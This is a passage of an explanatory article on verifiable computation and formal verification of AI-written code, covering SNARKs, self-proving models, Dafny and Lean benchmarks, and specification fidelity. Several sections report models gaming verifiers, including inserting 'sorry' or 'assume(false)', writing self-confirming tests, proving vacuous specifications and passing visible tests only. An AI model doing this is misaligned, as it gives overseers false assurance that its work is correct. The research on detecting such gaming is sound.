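3. The verifier asks for g(5, Y), which is really 5 − 4Y. The prover again has to send something false, such as 5 + Y, which gives 5 + 6 = 11.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 8, and computes g(5, 8) itself. The result is −27, while the prover's polynomial gives 13, so the verifier rejects.

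A cheating prover goes undetected only if a false polynomial agrees with the true one at the random number. Two different straight lines agree at no more than one point, so the chance is at most 1/101 per round. With 300 variables, the verifier needs 300 rounds instead of 2³⁰⁰ additions, and a larger modulus makes the chance of error negligible. Even an honest prover may still have to do an enormous amount of work.

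### Succinct proofs that a program ran correctly

A SNARK, or succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge, uses similar mathematics to prove that a particular program produced a particular output. The proof is a short file that anyone can check much faster than they could rerun the program. The word "argument" means the guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power.

In outline, the prover runs the program, records every step, and encodes the record as polynomials. It then sends a commitment, a short fingerprint of the polynomials that prevents it from changing them later. The processor's rules become equations between the polynomials, and a record with even one false step breaks at least one equation. The verifier tests the equations at a random point. If the polynomials have degree one billion and there are 2¹²⁸ possible points, a false equation passes with probability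 below one in 10²⁹. To avoid exchanging messages with the verifier, the prover derives the random point from a hash, also a short fingerprint, of everything it has sent so far.

A valid SNARK shows that the stated program ran correctly, but not that the program meets its specification. For example, the sorting program that loses repeated numbers returns (2) for the input (2, 2), and a SNARK would correctly prove that it does. The proof rules out a faulty processor or a dishonest server, but the fault in the program remains. The cryptographer Justin Thaler writes in a16z crypto's *The path to secure and efficient zkVMs* (2025) that proving a run "has limited value if the bytecode itself is flawed" (bytecode is the compiled program). The SNARK is more useful if the stated program has been proved correct or is itself a checker. For instance, a prover could run a verified checker on a terabyte-sized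 certificate and send users only a short proof that the checker accepted it.

A zkVM can produce a SNARK for a run of any program compiled for its processor, so developers don't need to know the cryptography. In 2025, Thaler estimated that producing the proof takes nearly a million times as much computation as running the program. In 2026, Rothblum, a cryptographer at the zkVM company Succinct, gave a range of 10,000 to a million times. zkVMs are also complicated enough to have bugs that let false proofs through. *Introducing zkvmBlast* (Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore, 2026) describes a tool that looks for these bugs by running the same program on several zkVMs.

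Specialised systems have far lower overhead. *Flock* (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, 2026) reported an overhead of less than 250 times for large batches of standard hash computations, which make up much of the work in blockchain applications. According to Rothblum, the figure is about 170 for the hash function SHA-256 and 245 for another, Keccak. He notes that the ordinary computation in this comparison doesn't use the processor's special hashing instructions, which would make it faster and the overhead larger. Two months later, *BinarySpartan* (Setty, 2026) matched or exceeded *Flock*'s peak speed, but neither result applies to arbitrary programs.

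A customer may want to know that a company ran the AI model it advertised and not a cheaper one, but full proofs of this are still slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a time of about 15 minutes for a system called zkLLM to prove one run of a language model with up to 13 billion parameters. The paper proposes checking a small random sample of the computation instead, which cuts the proving time to milliseconds.

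In their method, the server commits to the value of every artificial neuron. The client picks a random output neuron and checks that its value follows from the true model's weights and the values of the neurons feeding into it. It then picks one of those neurons, checks it in the same way, and continues back to the input. Checking isolated neurons worked badly because the values of different models often diverged only in the later layers. In experiments, the path test always caught a substituted model that behaved very differently. The researchers also tried several ways of forging the values, and the test detected them all. These results cover only particular attacks, whereas a SNARK's guarantee covers every attack within its cryptographic assumptions.

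### Models that prove their own answers

A SNARK could prove that a language model produced a given answer, but the user usually wants to know whether the answer is right. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to prove that its answer is correct through an interactive proof with a verifier. People write the verifier by hand and prove that, for every input and every model, it has only a small chance of accepting a wrong answer (its soundness error).

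A model's verifiability is the rate at which the verifier accepts its answers, measured on inputs from a given distribution. If the verifier accepts 96% of the time and its soundness error is at most 1%, the model must be right on at least 95% of those inputs. More usefully, the user can check each answer and ask the model to try again if the verifier rejects it.

They tested the idea on greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000, using a small language model with 6.3 million parameters. The proof was the pair of multipliers s and t that serves as a certificate for this problem. They compared several ways of training:

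| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not measured |
| Examples of answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that also show intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

With plain examples, the model gave correct answers that it could not prove on more than a third of the inputs. With reinforcement learning, the model generated its own proofs, and training strengthened only those the verifier accepted. Reinforcement learning took four million training steps, while training on examples that included some intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm took only 100,000. The model trained on these examples also learned to prove answers that needed more intermediate steps than the examples showed.

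The experiment is a modest test of the theory. The verifier sent the model no questions and used no random numbers, and Euclid's algorithm produces the same certificates instantly and without errors. Each new task would also need its own verifier and, with current methods, its own model. Still, Amit and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of their training method.

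Other researchers replace the handwritten verifier with a learned one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes work, including a 2025 study by Hammond and Adam-Day, in which a prover and a verifier train against each other. This could extend the approach to questions for which nobody can write a verifier, but the guarantee no longer holds automatically. *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that a language model acting as verifier may miss a flawed argument or reject a good one when the subject is near the limit of its ability.

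Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, keep a precise verifier but let the computation use a source that has no simple mathematical description, such as human judgement. Their protocols can work if the result is robust, meaning it stays the same if a small fraction of the judgements change. If up to 1% can change, the verifier needs on the order of 100 judgements, however many the full computation uses. But robustness is a demanding condition. One of their motivating examples is a long contract in which every passage has to be right. If the contract has 1,000 passages, a single bad one changes the verdict, so the verifier would save few or no judgements. Asking several people about each passage would reduce mistakes, but changing the judgements on one passage, only a thousandth of the total, could still change the verdict.

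Spot checks work better for claims about averages. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, consider an auditor checking a company's claim about its model, such as that 5% of the model's responses are harmful. Suppose the true rate is 10%. The auditor picks 10,000 random inputs, and the company labels the model's responses. To report 5%, the company has to mislabel about 500 of them. If the auditor then relabels 90 responses at random, the chance of missing every false label is about 1%. In general, to detect a difference of g, the auditor has to label about 1/g responses, instead of about 1/g² without the company's help.

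The company has to submit its labels before the auditor chooses which to check, and the two have to agree closely on what counts as harmful. Couteau and colleagues' protocol for differing judgements gives a guarantee only if g is more than twice the average disagreement. If the auditor and the company disagree on 3% of responses, the guarantee can't cover a difference of 5 percentage points. A successful audit doesn't show that any particular response is harmless. It applies only to the model and the kind of inputs the auditor used, so the company needs a new audit if it updates the model.

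## Proofs that cover every input, and machine-written code

The checks described so far examine a program's answers one at a time or take a random sample of them. A proof about the program can cover every answer it can give, even when there are infinitely many inputs, because the proof treats the input as an unknown, as algebra does. The proof then needs only one argument for each line of the program, however many times that line runs.

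Verifiers automate most of this work. In Dafny, for example, a programmer writes the precondition after the word "requires" and the postcondition after "ensures". Dafny derives proof obligations, which are logical statements that together guarantee the postcondition for every permitted input. According to *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), Dafny translates the program into a simpler language called Boogie, turns the result into proof obligations, and passes these to the solver z3. The solver looks for values that make an obligation false. If there are none, the obligation is true.

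### How a program becomes a list of obligations

For a program without loops, a verifier can start from the postcondition and work backwards, using a rule from Hoare's 1969 paper. If a condition must be true after the assignment y := y + 3, then the same condition with y + 3 in place of y must be true before it. For example, if y > 10 must be true after the assignment, then y + 3 > 10, or y > 7, must be true before it. The verifier repeats this line by line back to the start of the program. It then has to prove that the precondition implies the condition it has reached.

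When one function calls another, the verifier uses the called function's specification and ignores its code. It must show that the precondition is true at the call, and can then assume the postcondition. A proof about a large program therefore splits into separate proofs about its functions, and a change inside one function leaves the other proofs intact as long as that function's specification stays the same.

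Loops need more help. Take a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
i := 0
s := 0
while i < n:
    i := i + 1
    s := s + i
```

The precondition is n ≥ 0 and the postcondition is s = n(n + 1)/2. The verifier can't work backwards through every pass, because it doesn't know how many there will be. Instead, someone has to supply an invariant, a condition that is true before the first pass and again after each one. Here it is

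s = i(i + 1)/2 and i ≤ n.

For n = 4, the pair (i, s) goes through the values (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 6) and (4, 10), and the invariant is true for all five. To prove it for every n, the verifier needs three obligations:

- At the start, i and s are both 0, so the invariant requires 0 = 0·1/2 and 0 ≤ n. The second part follows from the precondition.
- If the invariant is true and i < n, it must still be true after one more pass. Working backwards through the two assignments turns this into s + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2 and i + 1 ≤ n. The first part holds because s is i(i + 1)/2, and adding i + 1 to that gives (i + 1)(i + 2)/2. The second holds because i and n are whole numbers and i < n.
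- At the exit, i < n is false, so i ≥ n. The invariant adds i ≤ n, so i = n, and therefore s = n(n + 1)/2.

This is a proof by induction on the number of passes. The last step needs the condition i ≤ n. Without it, for n = 4, the verifier could not rule out that the loop ends with i = 6 and s = 21.

The three obligations establish partial correctness. To show that the loop also stops, the verifier needs a quantity that falls with each pass and can't go below zero. Here n − i works, since it falls by 1 each time and the invariant keeps it from becoming negative.

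If the programmer swaps the two lines inside the loop, the program adds i to s before increasing i. The second obligation then becomes s + i = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, which z3 can refute with i = 0, s = 0 and n = 1. These values also show the bug, because for n = 1 the program adds 0 instead of 1.

The verifier can also reject a correct program. If the invariant is only i ≤ n, the first two obligations are true, but the third fails because the invariant doesn't restrict s. Erfan and colleagues' illustration has the same problem. It counts the values of x from 0 to L for which a quadratic expression is divisible by d. The printed invariant limits x to between 0 and L + 1 but doesn't mention the counter, so the verifier can't prove the final count correct. The invariant should also require the counter to equal the number of suitable values below x. Finding such conditions takes insight into why the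 program works, and Erfan and colleagues cite research that identifies this as the main bottleneck in writing verified software.

A proof may also have to show that a program's numbers stay within the limits of their types. Dafny's whole numbers have no upper limit, but a signed 32-bit number can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and the numbers from 1 to 65,536 add up to 2,147,516,416. Verus, the verifier for Rust programs, requires a proof that each sum fits into its number type. With 32-bit numbers, it would reject the summation program until the programmer added the precondition n ≤ 65,535. Someone testing the program on a few small numbers would probably miss the problem.

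### Choosing between a proof and a run-time check

The summation program is easy either to check at run time or to prove correct. A run-time checker could compute n(n + 1)/2 and compare it with s, which adds a few operations to each run, while the proof takes one line of invariant and adds nothing to the running time. The difference in effort is much larger for real software. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C, whose proof took 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line.

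Answer checking is usually the better choice when the program is large or changes often and a short checker exists, as with SAT solvers such as CaDiCaL. It also catches hardware faults.

A proof is better than checking answers when the harm happens before there is an answer to check. If a program copies a message into a stretch of memory too short to hold it, an attacker may take control of the machine while the program is still running. Some requirements also can't be checked from a single answer. For instance, a server's reply to one user should not depend on another user's password, but the reply alone doesn't show whether it does. And if a short function runs billions of times a day, even a quick check may take more resources in total than a single proof.

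These comparisons depend on how much work a proof takes. Tan (2026) reports in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that published projects often needed three to ten lines of proof per line of code, and that few people can write such proofs productively. If language models can write them, proofs become practical for much more software, including code the models write themselves.

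### Models that write the code and the proof

Kleppmann considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models. A model that invents a false step does little damage, because the proof checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. Nobody has to read an accepted proof to rely on it, just as nobody has to read a program to rely on answers that a sound checker has accepted.

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses "vericoding" to mean generating code from a formal specification, along with a proof that the code meets it. The paper contrasts this with "vibe coding", in which a model writes code from a description in ordinary language, without a proof.

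One task is to add two binary numbers, each given as a list of digits with the smallest place first. The list (1, 1) stands for 3, and (1, 0, 1) for 5. The precondition is that both lists contain only zeros and ones. The postcondition is that the result does too, and that its value is the sum of the two input values. For 3 and 5, the program could return (0, 0, 0, 1), which stands for 8, or (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), because an extra zero at the end doesn't change the value. Carrying digits isn't part of the specification, so the model has to come up with that step itself and prove that it works.

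Their procedure for each task is a loop:

1. The model receives the specification with gaps where the code and proof belong, and fills the gaps.
2. A program searches the model's text for known ways around the verifier. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. In Verus, "assume(false)" tells the verifier to accept a false statement, from which it can derive anything.
3. The verifier checks the completed file. If both checks succeed, the task counts as solved.
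4. Otherwise the model receives the error messages and tries again. It has five attempts, or ten for a difficult set of tasks about very large numbers.

The model may change the code as well as the proof between attempts, which is useful because a simpler program may be easier to verify. Some tasks also come with ordinary tests. The researchers hid these from the models and ran them only afterwards, because a model that sees the tests can easily write a program that does nothing more than pass them.

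The benchmark has 12,504 specifications. The experiments used the 10,868 that remained after automatic quality checks.

| Language | Specifications | Used in experiments | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 2,334 | 82% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 2,166 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 6,368 | 27% |

Part of the gap comes from the languages. In Dafny and Verus, a solver carries out the routine proof steps, while in Lean the model has to write many more of them. The tasks also differ, because 4,006 of the 6,368 Lean tasks come from a collection that the researchers didn't translate into Dafny or Verus. Some of these require several functions and a proof that they work together. The table therefore doesn't show how much harder it is to verify the same program in Lean.

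Adding a description in ordinary language to the formal specification made no significant difference. Models had also improved at the easier task of verifying an existing Dafny program, from 68% to 96% in a year. The researchers read a sample of the translated specifications and found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy, so some of the successes may mean little.

### Progress since the 2025 results

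The scores in the table are from September 2025, and current models are much stronger. Tan also improved results without changing the model, by changing how it searched for Lean proofs. His system splits a proof into smaller goals, looks up relevant definitions and existing theorems, and abandons attempts that stop making progress. On a pilot set of tasks from the vericoding benchmark, it solved 69.2%, while the same model solved 46.2% when it only used error messages to repair its attempts. The pilot tasks were probably easier than the average Lean task, since 46.2% is already well above 27%.

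Tan's procedure made less difference on harder material. On VERINA, another Lean benchmark, it solved 7 of 42 tasks that had remained unsolved. He also built a benchmark from the verification of a cryptography library used by the messaging app Signal, and describes his first results on it as weak. In a large project, unlike a small, self-contained task, the model has to find the facts it needs among many files.

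Erfan and colleagues gave models the harder task of writing the specification as well as the code and proof. They tested seven models with downloadable weights on 11 programming-contest problems in Dafny. Almost every attempt failed when the models saw only the problem text. When the researchers also supplied the function's name and types and returned the verifier's error messages, GPT-OSS 120B went from passing none of the problems to passing nine. The best model, the much smaller Gemma 4-31B, passed ten. Since a model could pass by writing a specification that requires almost nothing, the researchers also ran the programs on test cases collected by competitive programmers. Eleven problems are too few to rank the models, but the improvement from zero to nine is unlikely to be luck.

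Mathematics gives a better idea of the scale that is now possible. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of that theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of all the theorems and stores their statements separately from their proofs, so one agent could use a theorem while another was still proving it. Specifications let people or agents divide up a large program in the same way. However, the agents had a detailed human proof to follow and a precise, well-known statement to prove, and most software has neither.

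### Copying existing software into a proof language

A vericoding task starts with a formal specification and an empty function, but most software that people depend on already exists, usually without an exact description of what it should do. One example is CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) points out that the Python manual covers normal use but gives little detail on odd cases, so in practice CPython's behavior defines the language.

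Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 copied CPython's functions into Lean, line by line. They first tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, then proved theorems about it. An agent that had not written the copy reviewed the result before it counted. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython, with 18,898 theorems and lemmas.

One of these functions counts the numbers in a range. For the range that starts at 0, goes up in steps of 3 and stops before 10, it computes 1 + (10 − 1 − 0)/3 = 4, for the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9. The original C code uses integers that wrap around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so the Lean copy must do the same. If the copy used ordinary whole numbers, a theorem about it might be false for the C function.

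The work produced 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are small, but about 55 let ordinary Python code crash Python or corrupt its memory. The theorems are about the Lean copies, and only tests connect those copies to the C code that people run. Tan describes a similar arrangement at Amazon, which has a Lean specification of its access-control language Cedar and tests the production Rust version against it.

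Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that formalising code with AI is an excellent way to find bugs, because it forces people and models to state their assumptions. But they say it doesn't yet show that the code is correct, because the proof covers only the model of the code and the specification that someone chose. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in making this point, but the CPython project supports it. If tens of thousands of test inputs missed a copying error there, every proof would still be valid, but some would not apply to the actual code.

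### Fuzz tests as theorems

Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, without copying the source code (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs are about the instructions that the processor executes, so a faulty compiler can't invalidate them.

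The project also needed specifications for software that had none. It took them from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source libraries through fuzzing. Each library in OSS-Fuzz has one or more small test programs that take any sequence of bytes as input and pass it to some of the library's functions. For an image library, a test program might try to open the bytes as an image file. The fuzzer runs this program and checks for crashes.

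Such a test program is already most of a specification. It identifies the functions to run, and the fuzzer's idea of failure supplies the postcondition. To turn the test into a theorem, one replaces "the inputs we tried" with "all inputs". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the resulting claim: for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. (An assertion is a condition that the programmer wrote into the code and expected always to be true.)

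Claude proved this for 239 test programs, or about two per library. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026), and are written for the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project, mentions a proof of about 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 processor instructions, or some 33 lines per instruction. Proofs of this length are too long for a person to read, but Rocq checks them, so people only need to read the theorem, which is much shorter, and the description of the processor and operating system it relies on.

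Trying to prove that a program never crashes is also a good way to find the bugs that make it crash. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed while it was working on the proofs. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Where Claude had to repair a library before it could complete the proof, the theorem applies to the repaired version. Someone who still runs the old version has no guarantee, and may well have the bug.

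The theorems apply only to programs compiled for RISC-V processors. Most desktop computers and servers use other kinds, for which the compiler produces different instructions. The theorems also assume a single thread, so they don't cover errors that occur when two parts of a program change the same data at once. According to OpenNET, the proofs also don't cover hardware faults or libraries that a program loads while it is running. Functions that no test program calls remain unproved.

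The property is also weak. A library that ignored its input and returned immediately would never crash, so it would satisfy the theorem. In Hellerstein's terms, this is a universal property, so Anthropic could apply it to 123 libraries without working out what each one is for. It is still useful, because attackers often exploit memory errors, and ruling them out helps users even if the library makes other mistakes.

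Claude proved stronger specifications in two further cases. One proof shows that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a data compression method, follows the published standard for that format. The other covers an interpreter for part of the Python language, which Claude wrote in Rust and verified in Verus. To test whether the formal rules matched real Python, the project ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both this interpreter and CPython. The results agreed for 99.95% of them, and OpenNET reports that the roughly 850 differences were known edge cases. The proof could not have revealed these differences, because it only establishes that the interpreter follows the formal rules.

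*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program, including its built-in standard C library, for 64-bit x86 processors, the kind most computers use. Leip believes it is the first published proof of this kind. The x86 instruction set is harder to describe formally than RISC-V, but a proof about machine instructions works for any compiler or programming language, even for instructions written by hand. The aim is a method that people can reuse for other x86 programs, whereas the Anthropic project has already produced proofs for more than a hundred libraries.

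### Reviewing the intention instead of the code

Fuzz tests have a built-in requirement that a program shouldn't crash, but only the people who want the software know the rules of their particular business. *PDD Kit* (Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for "proof-driven development" (PDD) from GitHub Next and Microsoft Research. The prototype asks people for these rules and uses Verus to check the code against them.

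They built it because they think the usual ways of supervising a coding agent no longer work well. A team may agree on a plan, but nothing forces the agent to follow it. The agent often writes its own tests, which tend to confirm what it built rather than what the team wanted. A person could read all the code, but an agent can produce tens of thousands of lines in one session, and reviewers start to skim. Asking the agent to write a specification and prove it isn't enough either, because models left to themselves tend to choose statements that are easy to prove and rule out very little. Lavaee and colleagues call this "vibe verification".

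PDD Kit divides the work as follows:

1. The team describes what it wants in plain language, such as "Only admin accounts get admin tokens." (A token is a piece of data that proves to other parts of the system what its holder may do.)
2. A planning tool reads the existing code and asks the questions that a careful reviewer would ask. It records the answers in a document called the intent artifact, which two reviewers have to approve.
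3. The tool turns the parts that it can formalise into Verus specifications. If these contradict each other, the team has to decide what it really wants.
4. The agent writes the code, and Verus checks a proof that the code meets the specifications for every input.
5. Tests cover the parts that Verus can't reach, such as a user interface or somebody else's cryptography library. A language model also looks for gaps and returns them to the agent.
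6. The reviewers receive a list of results that shows whether each one rests on a proof or on tests.

The rule about admin tokens shows why the second step matters. As a postcondition, it might require the account to be an admin account whenever the function returns an admin token. A program that never issues admin tokens satisfies this, so the team probably also wants a rule that administrators receive a token when they ask for one. The team may also have to decide what happens to a token when its owner stops being an administrator. Verus can't make these decisions, but it can check that the agent's code follows them.

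The reviewers don't need to know Verus, so ordinary teams can use the method. But the reviewers approve the rules in English while the proof uses the formal version, so they depend on the tool to translate the rules correctly. Lavaee and colleagues expect people to spend more time on planning and much less on reading code. They illustrate this with a diagram, but note that its proportions are not measured. The saving will probably be greatest where a few short rules govern a lot of code, as with permissions or payments. It will be smaller for a user interface, where much of what the team wants is hard to write as a rule and someone still has to look at the result.

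## Whether the specification says what was wanted

When a team uses PDD Kit, its reviewers approve a rule in English and Verus proves that the code satisfies a formal version of it. Verus can't check that the two versions mean the same thing, because it receives only the formal one. Every checker and verifier has this limit. A proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show how well the specification captures what its author wanted, which is called specification fidelity.

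*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the task "return the maximum" of a list of numbers. If the postcondition requires only that the result isn't negative, a program that ignores the list and always returns 0 satisfies it. For the list (5, 3, 7), the user wanted 7 but gets 0, along with a valid proof. This is a false acceptance, in which a check passes an answer that isn't what was wanted.

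The same postcondition is also too strong, because it rejects −3 as the maximum of (−5, −3). A programmer who tried to verify a correct program would discover the mistake, but one who tried to verify the program that always returns 0 would not.

More formal work alone can't show that a specification says what was wanted. Somebody could write a second specification and prove it equivalent to the first, but then the second one has to match what was wanted. Eventually, a person or a model has to compare a formal text with an intention that exists only in ordinary language or in someone's head.

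### How little a verified program may prove

Vempaty and colleagues argue that evaluations of AI-written code often use a single number for three different things: whether the verifier accepted the program, whether the proof refers to the intended specification, and whether that specification captures the requirement.

A proof can bypass a specification that is in a separate file. The specification file might define exactly what a maximum is, under the name MaxCorrect. But if the program's postcondition never mentions MaxCorrect, Dafny doesn't check the program against that definition. The researchers therefore wrote a quick check that at least one postcondition names a definition from the specification file.

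In one test of a published method in which a model writes a program in Dafny and then converts it to Python, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 1,640 programs for HumanEval, a set of 164 simple programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of them, but only 1.9% of the accepted programs referred to a definition from the specification. On two other sets of tasks, 2.7% and 2.3% of the accepted programs did.

The method's prompt explains much of this. Its example shows a function without a postcondition, followed by sample calls with their expected results. Dafny assumes those results during the proof and tests them only when the program runs. The model copied the pattern, and 94.7% of the accepted HumanEval programs had no postcondition. Dafny had still proved some properties of these programs, such as termination, but not that their answers were right.

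Most of the programs were right anyway, since 92.6% passed HumanEval's ordinary tests. Someone who trusted them because 99.1% were "verified" would usually have got a working program, but the proof would have done little to ensure that it worked.

Vempaty and colleagues stress that a missing reference does not prove a specification is empty. For a function that should double a number x, "the result equals 2x" is a complete postcondition, but it fails their check because it names no separate definition. A postcondition that names a definition true of every output would pass. The 1.9% is therefore a poor estimate of how many specifications were meaningful. The 94.7% is more informative, because without a postcondition the verifier has no requirement on the program's answer to prove.

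The researchers' own pipeline is stricter and delivers only components that pass the check. They used it to write Rust programs for two benchmarks, then ran hidden tests on the programs whose components all had proofs. On the first benchmark, 124 of 1,080 failed (11.48%). On the second, a subset of the VeriContest benchmark, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.82%).

When a proved program gives a wrong answer, the most obvious explanation is that its specification permits that answer. The failure could also come from the translation to Rust, because the proofs covered only the Dafny code, or from a mistake in the test software, a wrong expected answer or a resource limit. Vempaty and colleagues don't say how many failures had each cause.

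Test failures also don't reveal a weak specification when the program is correct. Of the 1,316 programs that passed VeriContest's hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed its checks of the precondition and postcondition. The rest seemed to be correct programs with faulty specifications. That does no immediate harm, but if somebody later introduces a bug, the program may still satisfy its specification.

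### Running the specification on right and wrong answers

One can test a postcondition without running the program it describes. It should accept right answers and reject wrong ones. For the input (5, 3, 7), three attempts at specifying the maximum do the following:

| The result must be | 7 (right) | 0 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0 | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| at least as large as every number in the list | accepted | rejected | rejected | accepted |
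| at least as large as every number in the list, and in the list | accepted | rejected | rejected | rejected |

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 1,006 programming-contest problems. Each problem comes with an English description, a Verus specification, a Rust solution that the contest website accepted, and a proof that the solution meets the specification. Their tool, Post2Exe, turns the postcondition into an executable program.

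1. Generate valid inputs and run the accepted solution on them. This gives an average of 246 right answers per problem.
2. Produce up to ten times as many wrong answers. A language model writes five plausible but faulty solutions, and another tool makes small changes to the code of the correct one. If these don't produce enough wrong answers, alter right answers directly.
3. Run the postcondition on the wrong answers. If it accepts one, it is incomplete, and an AI agent has to repair it.

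The proof already covers the right answers, because it shows that the accepted solution always satisfies the specification.

Post2Exe exposed 60 incomplete postconditions in specifications that human experts had already reviewed for this fault. One was for the problem of finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, where the answer should be (−1, −1) if the number is absent. The postcondition did not require each position to be either −1 or non-negative, so it accepted (−9, −8). The reviewers may have missed this because no sensible program would return such an answer.

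The method finds a gap in a postcondition only if it tries a wrong answer that the postcondition accepts. If the tests for the maximum had included 0 and 5 but not 8, the second postcondition in the table would have passed. Post2Exe also couldn't convert about 15% of the postconditions, including some with conditions on infinitely many values, and people had to review those. The method doesn't test preconditions, and it needs a solution known to be correct, which contest problems have but new software usually lacks.

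*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more deliberate way to choose the tests. A language model first splits the request into separate requirements, then writes tests for each. For "find the most frequent element", the requirements are that the list isn't empty, that no other element occurs more often than the result, and that a particular rule settles ties. One test uses the list (1, 2). Both numbers occur once, and the tie rule makes 2 a wrong answer, so a draft specification that accepts 2 fails. Because the test is linked to the tie rule, the failure identifies which clause the model needs to repair. Once all tests pass, the model tries to write new ones that the specification fails.

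With Claude Opus 4.5, this procedure scored 86.6% on writing specifications for VERINA. It beat simpler methods using the same models by up to 31.8 points. Its weakness is that the model may miss a requirement in the first step, when it splits up the request. It then writes no tests for that requirement, and only the later search for counterexamples might reveal the omission.

### Mutation as a measure of completeness

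Faulty programs can also be used to score a specification. Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, make small changes to a correct program and count how many of the resulting "mutants" violate the specification. A specification that rejects more mutants is probably more complete.

A program can find the maximum of a list by going through it and replacing a stored number whenever it meets a larger one. Changing "larger" to "smaller" makes the program find the minimum instead. If all the numbers in the list are non-negative, so is the minimum, and a postcondition that requires only a non-negative result doesn't detect the fault. Changing "larger" to "larger or equal" doesn't affect the answer, so this mutant isn't faulty and shouldn't count against a specification that accepts it.

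To see whether the score matched human judgement, Le-Cong and colleagues asked people to assess 20 specifications written by language models. The eight they judged complete caught 91% of the mutants on average, and the other twelve caught 77%. Agreement between the score and the human judgements was 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This supports the method, though 20 specifications is a small sample, and 77% is a high score for specifications judged incomplete.

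A high score also means little if the original program is wrong. Le-Cong and colleagues define completeness relative to the program, and they use only programs they have checked by hand. On a program with a bug, the method would give a high score to a specification that described the bug exactly. The same problem arises whenever a model derives a specification from existing code instead of from the request.

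### Comparing the specification with the request

*Post2Exe* and mutation both need a correct program. When nobody has one, it is still possible to check whether the code, the specification and the English description agree with each other. *Clover* (2023) does this by having a language model rebuild each of the three from another:

- For the code and the specification, Dafny proves that the code meets the specification. The model also writes new code from the specification alone, and Clover compares the outputs of the two programs on sample inputs.
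- For the specification and the description, the model writes a new version of each from the other. A formal tool compares the two specifications, and a language model compares the two descriptions.
- For the code and the description, the model again writes a new version of each from the other.

A model given only "the result is at least 0" might well write a program that returns 0. For (5, 3, 7), the original program returns 7, so Clover would report the disagreement. But if the function were named "maximum", the model might guess the intent and write a correct program despite the bad specification.

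Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *claimcheck* that Clover's comparison of descriptions, on its own, accepted all 60 correct examples and rejected 40% to 70% of each kind of incorrect example on the first attempt. Clover's other comparisons can catch some of the rest. None of them helps if one model wrote the code, the specification and the description from the same misunderstanding, because then all three agree.

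Claimcheck concentrates on the comparison between the specification and the original request. The direct way is to show a model both and ask whether they match. Amster and colleagues suspected that the request biases the model. After reading "sort a list", it may assume that the specification is about sorting and overlook a missing condition. They therefore divide the work between two models:

1. The first model translates the specification into plain English without having seen the request.
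2. The second model, the judge, compares this translation with the request. It doesn't see the specification.

In one example, the request is to remove the first element of an array, but the postcondition requires the result to equal the part of the array from position 0 up to, but not including, the last position. This looks plausible but removes the wrong element. The first model writes that the result contains all elements except the last, and the judge immediately identifies the mismatch with the request.

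To measure how well this works, the researchers assembled 3,234 pairs, each consisting of a request and either a Dafny specification or a mathematical statement in Lean, Isabelle or Rocq. In the incorrect pairs, someone had altered the request or the formal text so that they no longer matched. All 182 incorrect Dafny examples still pass the verifier. About a third of the pairs contain a harmless change, such as adding "and true" to a condition, so that a judge can't succeed just by noticing an edit.

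The scores below are macro recall, which averages the percentage of correct pairs that the judge accepts and the percentage of incorrect pairs that it rejects. A judge that always gave the same answer would score 50.

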